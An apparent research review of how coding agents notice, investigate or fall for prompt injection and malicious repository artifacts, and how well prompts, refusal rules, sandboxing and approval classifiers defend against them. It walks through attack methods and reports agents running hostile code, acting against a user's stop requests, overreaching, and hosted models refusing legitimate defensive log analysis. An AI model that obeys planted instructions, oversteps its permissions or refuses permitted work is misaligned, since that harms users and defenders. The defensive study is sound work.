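Saying that an agent "caught" an attack can mean that it noticed something odd, told the user, investigated, or changed what it was about to do. An agent can do any of these without the others. In the Friendly Fire attack, for example, Opus 4.8 noticed the mismatch and ran the program anyway. Only changing the planned action prevents a compromise, and the agent has to do this before the hostile code runs. Noticing and investigating are useful because they can lead to that change, and a late warning can still help the user limit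 the damage.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it grades an agent's steps after the agent encounters planted instructions. One label is for reasoning that never considers the danger, another is for an explicit defensive judgment that the agent acts on, and a third is for recognising the risk but doing nothing effective about it.

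An agent can also escape an attack without being suspicious, so a failed attack is poor evidence that the agent recognised it. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) examined 5,629 runs in which two coding agents, Gemini and Qwen, worked with a malicious skill file. The attack failed in 843 runs, but the agent explicitly refused in only 112 of those, or 2 per cent of all runs. In some of the other failures, the agent mentioned the planted step and went on with its coding task.

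### Two agents that changed course

*YOLO is Russian Roulette* reports that the attack succeeded in nine of ten puzzle trials in June 2026. In those nine, Codex ran the scrambled program without finding the hidden code. The scrambling made inspection laborious but still possible, since in the remaining trial Codex reverse-engineered the program, found that its hidden purpose was to open a calculator, and did not run it.

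Codex's reason for stopping is less reassuring, because it may have left the program alone once running it had become pointless. It wrote that the program would not print the key Codex was looking for, guessed that the key was "calculator", and went back to the puzzle. Still, Codex had identified what the program did before deciding, so it would at least have had the chance to reject a harmful one.

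In the other case, which involved a real attacker, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked automated workflows in public GitHub projects in late February 2026. The account described itself as an autonomous AI security researcher, and it got its own code to run in several of the projects, as Sharma reports in *hackerbot-claw* (2026) for StepSecurity. One target used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 to review proposed changes. The attacker proposed a change that replaced the project's instruction file for Claude with orders to deface the README, commit the result and post a comment approving the change.

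The workflow loaded the attacker's file as if it were the project's own guidance. Claude identified it as a prompt injection, carried out none of the orders and opened its review with a warning to the maintainers. It advised them to reject the change and have a maintainer review any future edit to that file. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Claude took 82 seconds to refuse. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again, with the orders rewritten as a policy on consistency. Claude noted in its reasoning that the instructions loaded in its session came from the change it was reviewing, and it refused again.

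Claude's suspicion was probably not the project's only protection. Sharma points out that the workflow let Claude read the proposal and post comments but not write files or commit anything, so it could not have defaced the README even if it had obeyed the orders. But it could have posted the false approval, and its suspicion seems to have been what stopped this attempt to corrupt a verdict.

Cohen calls the refusal the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack at the point of execution. There were at least two similar refusals. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe how the same account filed two bug reports with the monitoring company Datadog, each containing orders for a Claude-based workflow that sorts incoming reports. Claude called both reports attempts at manipulation and ignored the orders. In one case it said it was doing so "per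 instructions", because Datadog had put defensive guidance in the prompt.

All four attempts told the model what to do, a kind of attack that developers train models to resist. Sonnet 4.6 was also among the models that ran the hostile program in Friendly Fire, where the documentation only recommended a tool. Hamsen and colleagues warn that modern models remain vulnerable, and they advise limiting an agent's tools and keeping secrets out of its reach.

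### Noticing without changing course

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measured how often a model expresses caution and acts unsafely in the same session. Three older OpenAI models reviewed a proposed code change in 693 simulated sessions. A reviewer's comment contained instructions to redirect the project's messages to an attacker's server, leak the project's secrets and contact an outside address, all of which the system prompt prohibited. In 269 sessions (39 per cent), the model used cautious wording and took an action that Leong counted as carrying out the attack. GPT-4.1-mini did both in all 59 sessions where the comment was disguised as the output of an automated security scan.

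These figures probably overstate the problem. Leong detected caution by searching for set phrases, and some of them, such as "this looks like", do not always express suspicion. The phrases could also appear after the agent had acted. In addition, 116 of the 269 sessions counted only because the agent had read the file of secrets, without sending it anywhere. Excluding those still leaves 153 sessions, or 22 per cent.

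An agent's private reasoning is little better as a guide to whether it will obey a planted instruction. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) looked at simulated banking tasks in which the same agent, starting from the same point, sometimes obeyed such an instruction and sometimes resisted it. The agent discussed the instruction in its reasoning in most of the runs where it obeyed and in nearly half of those where it resisted. In one run, the agent did not mention the planted text in the first half of its reasoning, then followed the text's instruction to change the account's password. Someone reading along would have learned at most whether the agent had noticed the instruction, not whether it would obey.

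The puzzle trials show the same gap between checking and acting. Codex once said it would inspect the program, then ran it without finishing the inspection. Copilot with Opus 4.8 read only the first 200 lines of the program it had downloaded, judged them harmless and ran the whole file, including a malicious part further down. In two of Codex's nine failures, the agent limited which environment settings the program would inherit, an apparent precaution that still left the program free to use the user's files and the network.

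What the user has asked for also affects whether reading leads to a warning. Zhu and colleagues separated the chance that an agent opened the poisoned file from the chance that it raised an alarm once it had:

| User's request | Opened the poisoned file | Raised an alarm, if opened | Attack succeeded, if opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the project | 86.4% | 35.7% | 26.4% |
| Run the tests | 72.3% | 11.3% | 51.3% |

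Multiplying the first two figures in each row gives the share of all runs in which the agent opened the file and raised an alarm. For running tests, that share is 0.723 × 0.113, or about 8 per cent. If the agent had opened the file every time and raised an alarm at the same rate, the share would have risen only to 11 per cent. Getting an agent to read more therefore helps little by itself. In one matched pair of runs on the same project, the agent spotted a suspicious setup step while installing the software, but treated a poisoned test file as ordinary infrastructure and kept running it.

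### Checking that weakens during a session

An initially careful agent may become less careful. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 and Gpt-5.6-Sol*, veganmosfet reports that after models thoroughly examined a harmless program, they tended to examine a similar second one, which contained the hidden code, less carefully. Both models ran it every time, and neither mentioned anything suspicious in its final report to the user. GPT-5.6 Sol also continued after its search tool described the attacker's address as unsafe to open.

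The experimenter inferred the loss of care from the logs and didn't report how often it happened. Not every agent becomes less careful, since the one Praetorian tested reread a file before every run. The lapse is understandable, though, because a clean result for one file is some evidence about a similar file when an honest programmer wrote both, even if it is almost no evidence when an attacker did.

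An agent may also fail to connect what it is about to do with something it read earlier. *SEAM* (2026) gave agents that operate a computer's screen tasks in which a fact about a person made an ordinary-looking action harmful. When asked at the confirmation step whether to proceed or stop, agents chose to stop in 29 to 45 per cent of harmful tasks if the fact was in the record in front of them, but in only 2 to 14 per cent if they had read it in an e-mail several screens earlier. *SEAM* did not test attacks on coding agents, but an agent that sees something odd in a README and runs a program forty steps later may have the same difficulty.

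In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website can earn an agent's trust and then exploit it. They built 56 simulated business systems, covering eight kinds of work and seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data, deleting records or running untrusted code. The user gave the agent a legitimate task, and the agent found a website that offered real help with it, which the agent could verify. After five helpful steps, the site asked for something harmful that the task did not require. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the harmful change took effect on the server.

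The attack succeeded in 48 of the 56 systems against Codex with GPT-5.5 (85.7 per cent), 38 against ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and 34 against Qwen Code with Qwen3.7-Plus, an average of 71.4 per cent. The researchers allowed two tries per system and counted it as breached if either worked, so Codex's average rate for a single try is between 62 and 86 per cent. Most of the seven harms involve no hostile code running, so they are not compromises in the sense used here. Subtracting the six harms other than running untrusted code from the paper's totals leaves 16 successes in 24 (67 per cent).

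The clearest evidence that earlier help mattered is that the attack succeeded more often with five helpful steps before the harmful request than with none. The success rate rose from 25 to 85.7 per cent of the systems against Codex, and from 37.5 to 67.9 per cent against ZCode. Without the earlier help, the attack did about as well against Codex as the best of the four older attacks used for comparison, which succeeded in 23 per cent. Two of the older attacks also became more successful when the same help preceded them.

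Xu and colleagues call this "trust-like" behaviour and do not claim to know what happens inside the model. More help also means a longer session and more work built on the site's advice, and either could make an agent less likely to stop. A test in which one site gives the help and another makes the request would show how much of the effect depends on trust in the source. The attack was also rather fragile, since removing any one of its five persuasive elements cut the success rate against Codex to 29 per cent or less.

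The attack succeeded much less often against a more cautious model. It worked in 25 per cent of the systems with GLM-5.1, which checked more things locally and rejected more suspicious actions, compared with 67.9 per cent with the newer GLM-5.3-Flash in the same harness. Caution may not be the only difference between the two models, but the result suggests that a newer model is not necessarily harder to deceive.

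### Whether a prompt can make an agent suspicious

Suspicion varies greatly between models and sessions. Zhu and colleagues tried to increase it with a few sentences of instruction, including rules that prohibited running unverified code or required confirmation before network requests. Codex warned users more often, but the rate of successful attacks did not clearly fall. Often the warning came too late to stop the hostile code.

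A more elaborate attempt measurably changed agents' actions. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model study known attacks and write up to 10,000 characters of guidance on recognising and refusing them, then put the guidance in the system prompt before the session began. Averaged over six models, harmful requests succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time without the guidance and 43.6 per cent with a version covering every class of attack in the benchmark. Guidance written for a single class lowered the rate to 14.5 per cent against that class, but a defender seldom knows which attack to expect.

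Wu and colleagues found that the models rarely refused legitimate work. Across 731 programming tasks, the average rate of refusal on safety grounds was 0.14 per cent, or about one task in 700. But each model only read a description of the task and gave a single reply, so the test did not measure whether a guided agent could still finish the work.

This omission matters because refusals account for only part of the benefit. With the general guidance, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose by about 17 percentage points, while the attack success rate fell by about 24. The rest of the fall came from agents that tried to do the harmful task and failed. In one extreme case, GPT-oss-120B with another version of the general guidance refused only 0.1 per cent of harmful requests, yet just 7.4 per cent succeeded. Perhaps the long prompt confused the model or made it less competent. If so, it might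 also fail at legitimate tasks, which counting refusals would not reveal.

The test also provides little evidence about lures, because the harmful requests came from the user and the benchmark did not separate out text planted in an artifact. An agent could become very good at recognising harmful requests and still believe a stranger's README, since a good lure contains no request that looks harmful.

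Narrower instructions can work very well against the attack they describe. *EVOMAL* (2026) studied coding agents that write skills for their own later use. An attacker can poison these skills by getting the agent to copy hostile code. Four lines in the system prompt told the agent to distrust a particular style of notice and refuse to reproduce it. Infection rates fell from between 20 and 42 per cent to at most 1.8 per cent, with no statistically significant loss in completed tasks. The lines also worked when the researchers reworded or adapted the attack, but they would presumably not stop a lure that contained no such notice.

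### Suspicion of where text comes from

Suspicion might make an agent useless. A repository's instructions are usually the quickest way to learn how its software works, and an agent that distrusted all of them could hardly install anything. *CARI* (2026) measured this effect by sending coding agents harmful requests through the output of failing tests and pairing each with a harmless request delivered in the same way. It compared a general warning that such output might be misleading with a strict policy that restricted whole classes of sensitive action.

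| Prompt | Model | Harmful requests carried out | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Strict policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

Most attacks still worked despite the warning. The policy stopped most attacks, but GPT-5.4-mini then completed only about one in five harmless requests, so few developers would keep the policy on.

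One reply is that the agent should base its suspicion on who supplied the text, not on how it sounds. Tone is a poor guide because honest documentation is often brusque and urgent, and attackers can be polite. Leong's experiment shows how much tone still influences models. Only the presentation of the injected comment changed; it always came from the same place and was written to elicit the same forbidden actions. The table gives the share of sessions in which the model carried out at least part of the attack, including those where it only read the secrets.

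| How the comment was presented | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt order | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Automated security scan | 36% | 100% | 44% |
| Order from a security team | 58% | 75% | 0% |
| Ordinary review feedback | 2% | 100% | 92% |

An agent that judged instructions by their origin would have treated the four rows alike, because a comment on a proposed change has no authority to override the system prompt, however its author words it. Claude's second refusal of hackerbot-claw came closer to this standard. The attacker had softened the tone, but Claude could see that the "project guidelines" were part of an outsider's proposal.

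Suspicion of this kind still lets an agent learn from a stranger's text. The agent can learn from a README how to run the tests, but the user decides whether to run them. To defend against their own attack, Xu and colleagues propose applying this idea to a list of sensitive actions. Before taking one, the agent checks whether the action comes from the user or a system rule, whether it could finish the task safely without the action, and whether a table of permissions allows it. The agent rejects the action if it fails any of these checks.

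With these checks in the system prompt, the attack failed in all 56 systems against both Codex and ZCode, and both agents completed every task. Without the checks, Codex had completed 94.6 per cent of tasks and ZCode 92.9 per cent. A simpler defence marked web content as untrusted and confined sensitive operations to internal workflows. It let through 12.5 per cent of attacks against Codex and 17.9 per cent against ZCode, and it reduced the share of tasks completed. Labelling the origin of content alone is apparently less effective than also checking whether the action is needed and allowed.

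The defence may be less reliable than its perfect score suggests. No attack succeeded in 56 attempts, but the true success rate could still be up to about 6 per cent, and the researchers tested the defence against the attack they had designed it to stop. They also built every task so that the agent could finish it without the harmful action, which made it unusually easy to judge whether the action was necessary. In practice, someone also has to write the list of sensitive actions and keep the permissions up to date.

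Agents sometimes compare sources without being told to. In *ClawSafety* (2026), 12 early attempts to mislead agents through web pages all failed because the agents had local files with different values and preferred those. This comparison requires an independent source, and an agent inspecting a stranger's repository may have only the stranger's files. The agent also needs the harness to supply reliable information about where data came from, since an attacker can forge a record that appears to come from a trusted source.

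Even knowing exactly where the setup step came from would not have protected an agent from 0DIN's lure, because the user's request required that step and nothing prohibited it.

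## Whether refusing to execute protects an agent

Refusing to execute means analysing an untrusted artifact without running its code. The agent opens the files, decodes what it can and reports what it found, including anything it could not determine by reading. An agent that never ran untrusted code would have been safe from 0DIN's lure, but it would also have failed to do what its user asked.

An agent that refuses to execute untrusted material can still read it and report on it, whereas refusing to analyse the material ends the work, which may be what the attacker wanted. People may say that the model "refused" in either case, even though the effects on a defender are opposite.

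The case for refusing to execute rests on four premises:

1. A compromise requires the attacker's code to run.
2. The agent can tell which of its actions would run that code.
3. The agent can do its task without those actions.
4. The agent keeps refusing when something in the artifact or the session pushes it to give in.

An agent that refused to execute any code could still leak a secret through its own tools or fall for a verdict attack. Neither counts as a compromise if the term is defined as requiring hostile code to run, so that definition leaves out a good deal of harm.

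Some evidence suggests that running less code helps against attacks that do need code to run. When Zhu and colleagues gave Codex very terse requests, attacks succeeded in 20.5 per cent of runs, compared with 25.8 per cent with the standard wording. In one matched pair, the terse request led the agent to run two test commands instead of six, and it stopped before it reached the hostile code, though it was no more alert to danger. The agent also completed fewer tasks with terse requests (54.7 per cent against 62.3 per cent), so part of the gain came from leaving work undone.

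### Actions that run code without looking like it

Refusing to run an artifact's code should be easier than detecting hostile code, because the agent only has to recognise that an action would run code from the artifact. In 0DIN's demonstration, Claude Code had little chance of recognising the hostile code, which was "three indirection steps away from anything Claude Code actually evaluated", according to a 0DIN statement that Falcon Internet quotes. But the set-up step was plainly code from the repository, so a rule against running such code would have covered it.

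Other actions are harder to recognise as execution. Many package managers run scripts written by a package's author when they install it. Building a project or running its tests also executes its author's code. Importing a module, even just to check that it is there, executes any code the author placed at the top level of the file. Loading data can also run code. Hugging Face reports that its July 2026 intruder got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing software to run code.

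Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested whether agents notice the danger in installing packages. They tampered with the set-up documentation of small Python projects and tried nine combinations of harness and model. The user asked the agent to install everything the project needed and then import its main module. In one scenario, the documentation pointed to an untrusted package server, which supplied a package containing code that ran on import.

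Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught this attack in all ten runs. Where it refused, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and read the code. It found that the code searched for keys and tokens, and reported that installing or importing the package would have run that code. This is the best outcome of refusing to execute, since the agent learned what the package did without exposing the user.

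Opus 4.8 was much less reliable in another harness. When Bagmar and Saraf gave it the same repository in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, it caught the attack in only nine of 30 runs. They attribute the difference to Claude Code's pause before each command, which gives the model a chance to act on its own reasoning. Whatever the cause, the model's knowledge that installation runs code did not reliably make it stop.

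Agents often flagged a problem only after installing the package. In 1,080 runs that tested whether agents would notice a wrong package name, they installed the wrong package 91 times and flagged the problem afterwards in 68 of those. An installation script would already have finished by then. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed the package from the untrusted server in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, it identified the package as malicious every time.

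Security tools can also run code to inspect it. Sophos, a security company, describes an incident in which a Claude model under test published a malicious package on the real public Python registry. It was available for about an hour and reached 15 legitimate systems. One was a security company's scanner that routinely installs packages to analyse them, and the code ran there. A scanner may do this deliberately on a machine prepared for it. An agent that installs a package on a developer's laptop to inspect it is doing the same thing on a machine that hasn't been prepared.

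### Packages that nobody had registered

Agents routinely install software on the strength of a company's own documentation. Many websites now provide a file called llms.txt, which helps AI agents find and read their content. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) describes a study in which researchers at an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 files of this kind. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site, pointed to a software package or domain name that nobody had registered.

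TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible reasons why the package names were unregistered, including renamed or abandoned packages, copying errors and documentation that a language model had made up. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted it within an hour, and a few dozen more installations followed. Records of which programs had started each installation showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

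The study gives no success rate because nobody knows how many agents read the files without installing anything. But it does show that real agents on corporate networks ran code from a stranger who had done little more than claim a name.

A rule against running code from untrusted artifacts might not have prevented this. The agents were following a real company's documentation, which contained an honest mistake and no planted instruction. To be safe, an agent would have to treat the package as untrusted even though it trusted the page that recommended it. Extending the rule to every package from a public registry would cover this case but also stop the agent from doing much of a developer's ordinary work.

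### Code that runs before the first prompt

Opening a project can also run code. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that when a user opened a repository in Codex or Claude Code and confirmed that the folder was trustworthy, the repository's own configuration could make the harness start a program from that repository. This happened before the user typed anything, without the model responding or the user approving a command.

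The model's disposition makes no difference here, because the harness acts before the model decides anything. Even an agent that always refuses to execute code would be compromised. Being able to recognise which of its own actions run code would not protect it either, because the harness takes the action.

Harness developers can close some of these routes. Codex now asks the user to review hooks, which are commands that a harness runs automatically at set points, such as the start of a session. Partly because of that control, Datadog Security Labs looked for other routes and found one that the review did not cover. Datadog sells a product that monitors coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its demonstrations do not depend on it.

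Both demonstrations require the user to trust the folder, but this offers less protection than it seems to because the agent cannot work normally without that trust. Attackers already use the same general approach. In the Contagious Interview campaign, once a developer trusted the fake recruiter's project, the code editor ran a task defined in that project. Datadog also cites three malicious packages that added Claude Code hooks, which ran whenever the user reopened an affected project. Datadog advises treating the decision to trust a project as equivalent to running its set-up script.

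### What an agent can learn by reading

Whether an agent can avoid running code depends on what the user wants. It can summarize code or give a first opinion on many suspect files just by reading them. If the user wants a stranger's project running, an agent that refuses to execute it can only explain the steps and leave the user to run them.

*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes a system that examined programs in a virtual machine with no network connection and never executed a sample. Only text and numbers left that machine, and the system marked any text taken from a file as a quotation before a model read it. Botelho's agent also reached correct verdicts by static analysis, though only on a handful of files.

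Packed programs are harder to inspect by reading alone, because they store their real code in compressed or encrypted form and restore it in memory when they start. Someone reading the file sees mainly the routine that restores the code. An agent can sometimes unpack the program with a standard tool, but the tool may not work if the program was packed with a custom packer. Code that a program fetches from a remote server is not in the file, and a copy downloaded for reading may differ from what the server sends later, as in 0DIN's demonstration.

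Scanners miss many malicious skills in practice. *AgentTrap* (2026), which tests how agents handle such skills, also measured how well scanners detect them beforehand. The best scanner from outside the project flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks (55 per cent), and the paper calls such scanning useful but incomplete. An agent that reads each file carefully might do better than a scanner, but neither can inspect content that is not in the files.

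An agent that refuses to run code can still use records of that code running elsewhere. In *What Malware Actually Does* (2026), a separate system executed programs in an isolated virtual machine and recorded their behaviour, and a language model then explained the records. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) similarly gives models logs from malware that has already run and tests them with questions about it. These logs are also untrusted artifacts, because the malware's author influences what appears in them, but reading them does not run the malware again.

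Running a program may not show whether it is safe either. *LCC-LLM* (2026) notes that advanced malware may delay its activity or detect that it is in an analysis environment, and that static analysis remains important for initially sorting files. When neither method gives an answer, refusing to execute the file becomes dangerous if the agent hides that it has no answer and calls the file safe.

### Pressure to give in

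Refusing to execute code leaves the work visibly incomplete when an agent faces a deadline, a puzzle or an error message. A deadline makes an unfinished answer look worse, a puzzle always has another step, and an error message makes running something look like a repair. The puzzle repositories succeeded against Codex in this way, whereas the AI Now Institute's attack needed only a recommendation in the documentation.

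Bagmar and Saraf's results suggest that agents are less cautious when given a persuasive reason to install a suspicious package. Across the nine combinations, agents installed an obviously misspelt package in two of 270 runs. When the documentation also gave a persuasive reason for using the wrong name, they installed the misspelt package in 36 of 270. The two sets used different package names, so the added reason may not explain the whole increase. Nearly all of these failures came from Cursor and from the two smaller Claude models in Claude Code.

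In another scenario, the documentation contained insistent claims that the project's own set-up procedure was essential and that installing by hand would fail. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 resisted in all ten runs, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 installed the hostile package in all ten. In Copilot, however, Sonnet 4.6 did not recognise the same attack in any of its ten runs. Resistance to pressure therefore seems to depend on the harness as well as the model.

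Bagmar and Saraf tested a program that failed with an error message recommending an extra package, and every combination refused to install it in every run. The agents noticed that the project's documentation did not mention the package and that the project didn't need it. But Claude Code followed the error message in 0DIN's demonstration, and in *CARI*, agents carried out most harmful requests that reached them through failing tests. Agents can evidently resist an error message that conflicts with the rest of a project, but they may still follow one that is consistent with it.

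Nobody seems to have tested whether a deadline alone makes an agent run code it had refused to run. The effect is plausible because agents readily continue with unfinished tasks, but the puzzle trials are not evidence about deadlines.

An agent can also lose the rule. Willison reproduces a February 2026 post by Summer Yue, who had told an agent to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete but to do nothing until she agreed. Her inbox was so large that the harness had to compact the session, replacing earlier conversation with a shorter version. The shorter version left out her instruction, and the agent acted without her approval and ignored her repeated requests to stop. If a responder typed "do not run anything" at the start of a long investigation, the agent could lose that instruction in the same way.

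Software outside the model can enforce a rule like this consistently. Bagmar and Saraf built a check that examines each installation command before it runs and can block it. It stopped 10 of the 11 attacks they tested, missing only the error-message attack, which all the models had resisted. However, they had designed the check for those attacks, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop new ones.

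### When a model refuses to analyse

In July 2026, by contrast, hosted models blocked Hugging Face's responders from analyzing the attack log, although reading a log runs no hostile code. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they "refused a large part of that work".

Hugging Face's first report attributes the blocking to the providers' safety guardrails, so a filter around the model, rather than the model itself, may have been responsible. Either way, the responders had to switch to GLM-5.2 to continue their investigation. A smaller company without suitable hardware, or without staff who could set up another model during an emergency, might have lost days.

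The models did almost the opposite of what a defender needs. Opus 4.8 ran a stranger's program during the AI Now Institute's security review, while an Opus model refused to read a log that could not execute anything. This is probably because filters respond to how dangerous material looks, and a log full of attack commands looks far more dangerous than a README recommending a security checker.

Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Those measures may well stop some attackers, but they put defenders at a disadvantage when the attacker uses a model without them.

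An attacker could try to cause such refusals, as the group behind GuardBreaker did. A defensive experiment by the security company Tracebit suggests that this can work. According to tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face's Incident Report, Context Bombs, AI does Cryptanalysis*, Tracebit planted text in decoy secrets to trigger an AI attacker's safety guardrails. Across 152 attacks by five models in a simulated cloud system, a single decoy cut the average rate of gaining administrator access from 57 to 5 per cent, and Opus 4.8's rate from 93 per cent to zero.

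These agents were already attacking a system, so their guardrails may have been easier to trigger than those of an agent examining a file for a defender. Still, the experiment makes GuardBreaker's method look more credible than the lack of known victims suggests. GLM-5.2 was one of the five models, so a responder who switches to it may still face the same problem.

### Evidence for a no-execution rule

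No published study appears to have isolated the effect of a no-execution rule by giving an agent the same artifacts with and without it. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closest, because its security rules included a ban on running unverified code. The table compares Codex with only ordinary productivity skills to Codex with those skills and the security rules. It gives the attack success rate for each task, averaged over the four wordings of the user's request. Each figure is based on about 160 runs.

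| User's request | Skills only | Skills and security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Install the project | 26.3% | 18.8% |
| Run the tests | 48.8% | 43.1% |
| Fix a bug | 9.6% | 11.9% |
| Add a feature | 16.9% | 15.6% |

Across all four tasks, the rate was 25.5 per cent without the rules and 22.3 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. It was 22.6 per cent when Codex had neither skills nor rules. The rate fell most for installation, but a fall that large would still occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time if the rules had no effect.

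The rate also fell in smaller sets of runs with other models and harnesses. With Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, it dropped from 9.0 per cent with skills alone to 4.0 per cent with the rules added. That result is more encouraging, but technical errors removed many of those runs from the comparison.

These figures are weak evidence against refusing to execute, because the experiment did not really test it. The ban came with other security rules, so its separate effect is unknown. It also conflicted with the tasks, since an agent could hardly run a stranger's test suite without executing unverified code, and Codex usually did what the user had asked. The experiment therefore shows that a written ban is unreliable when the user's request requires execution. This conflict does not arise when a responder only wants an explanation of a suspect file.

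The wording of the ban may matter too. Bagmar and Saraf gave Codex increasingly specific advice about checking where packages came from. The rate at which it detected a hidden package source rose from zero to 93 per cent, but it still installed a package version with a known flaw every time. With Sonnet 4.6, an instruction that mentioned vulnerable versions raised refusals from two in ten to ten in ten. Similarly, an agent told not to "run scripts" might still install a package, so a useful rule would name installing, building, testing and importing.

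A fair test would use tasks that an agent can complete by reading, and would add the rule in half the runs. It would not need to be very large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the compromise rate from 20 to 10 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each condition would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.1² ≈ 196 runs

The researchers would have to use system records to determine whether the artifact's code ran, since an agent's own account may be wrong. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which runs agent skills in a sandbox to find malicious ones, already separates the agent's report from the records of processes, files and network traffic. The researchers would also have to count completed tasks, because an agent that did nothing would never be compromised.

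## Approval and isolation around the agent

An agent may not follow a rule against running untrusted code, but measures outside the model can still protect its user. Approval determines whether a command can run. Isolation, or sandboxing, limits which files, credentials and networks the command can reach while it runs. Anthropic makes this distinction in its Claude Code documentation and describes its approval classifier as "not an isolation boundary".

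A rough formula shows where each measure helps. Leaving aside false verdicts, the loss a user should expect from one artifact is

P(hostile) × P(its code runs | hostile) × loss if it runs

Approval lowers the chance that hostile code runs, and isolation lowers the loss when it does. A classifier that stops nine hostile artifacts in ten cuts the expected loss by 90 per cent, but the tenth can still take everything on the machine. Isolating the agent on a machine that holds nothing of value keeps the loss near zero even if hostile code runs every time.

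### How auto mode approves commands

Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an approval classifier reviews those actions instead of the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. One scans what the agent reads, such as files and web pages, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent. The other is a classifier that judges shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the material the agent has read so that planted text can't reach the classifier.

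The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favours blocking. It then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged and allows those it reclassifies as safe. Anthropic tested an early version, running on Sonnet 4.6, with and without this second stage.

| Error | Number of actions tested | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless action blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
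| Real overreaching action allowed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempt to leak data allowed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With the second stage, auto mode interrupts about one harmless action in 250 instead of one in 12, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. It missed 17 per cent of 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic calls this figure "the honest number" because the actions were real. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. All 52 actions were mistakes by an overeager agent, so the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier does against an attacker.

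### The comparison with human approval

Anthropic's case for auto mode is largely that people do the same job badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands, and its published counts give this breakdown:

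| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

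Adding a tester to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files are at risk, though the 97 per cent approval rate suggests that developers aren't very careful either. A bigger limitation for inspecting artifacts is that the test used clearly dangerous commands, so it can't show whether auto mode or a person would have stopped the ordinary-looking setup step in 0DIN's repository. Responders who open a file because they suspect it may also read a request more closely than someone halfway through a coding task.

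Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in their work.

The classifier has also improved. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then retested it with others it had held back. Across both sets, the classifier missed 7 per cent of attacks, down from 12 per cent.

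### The prompt-injection evaluation

Anthropic's best-known result is that none of 720 attempted attacks succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. It comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and counted an attack as successful if it led to an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

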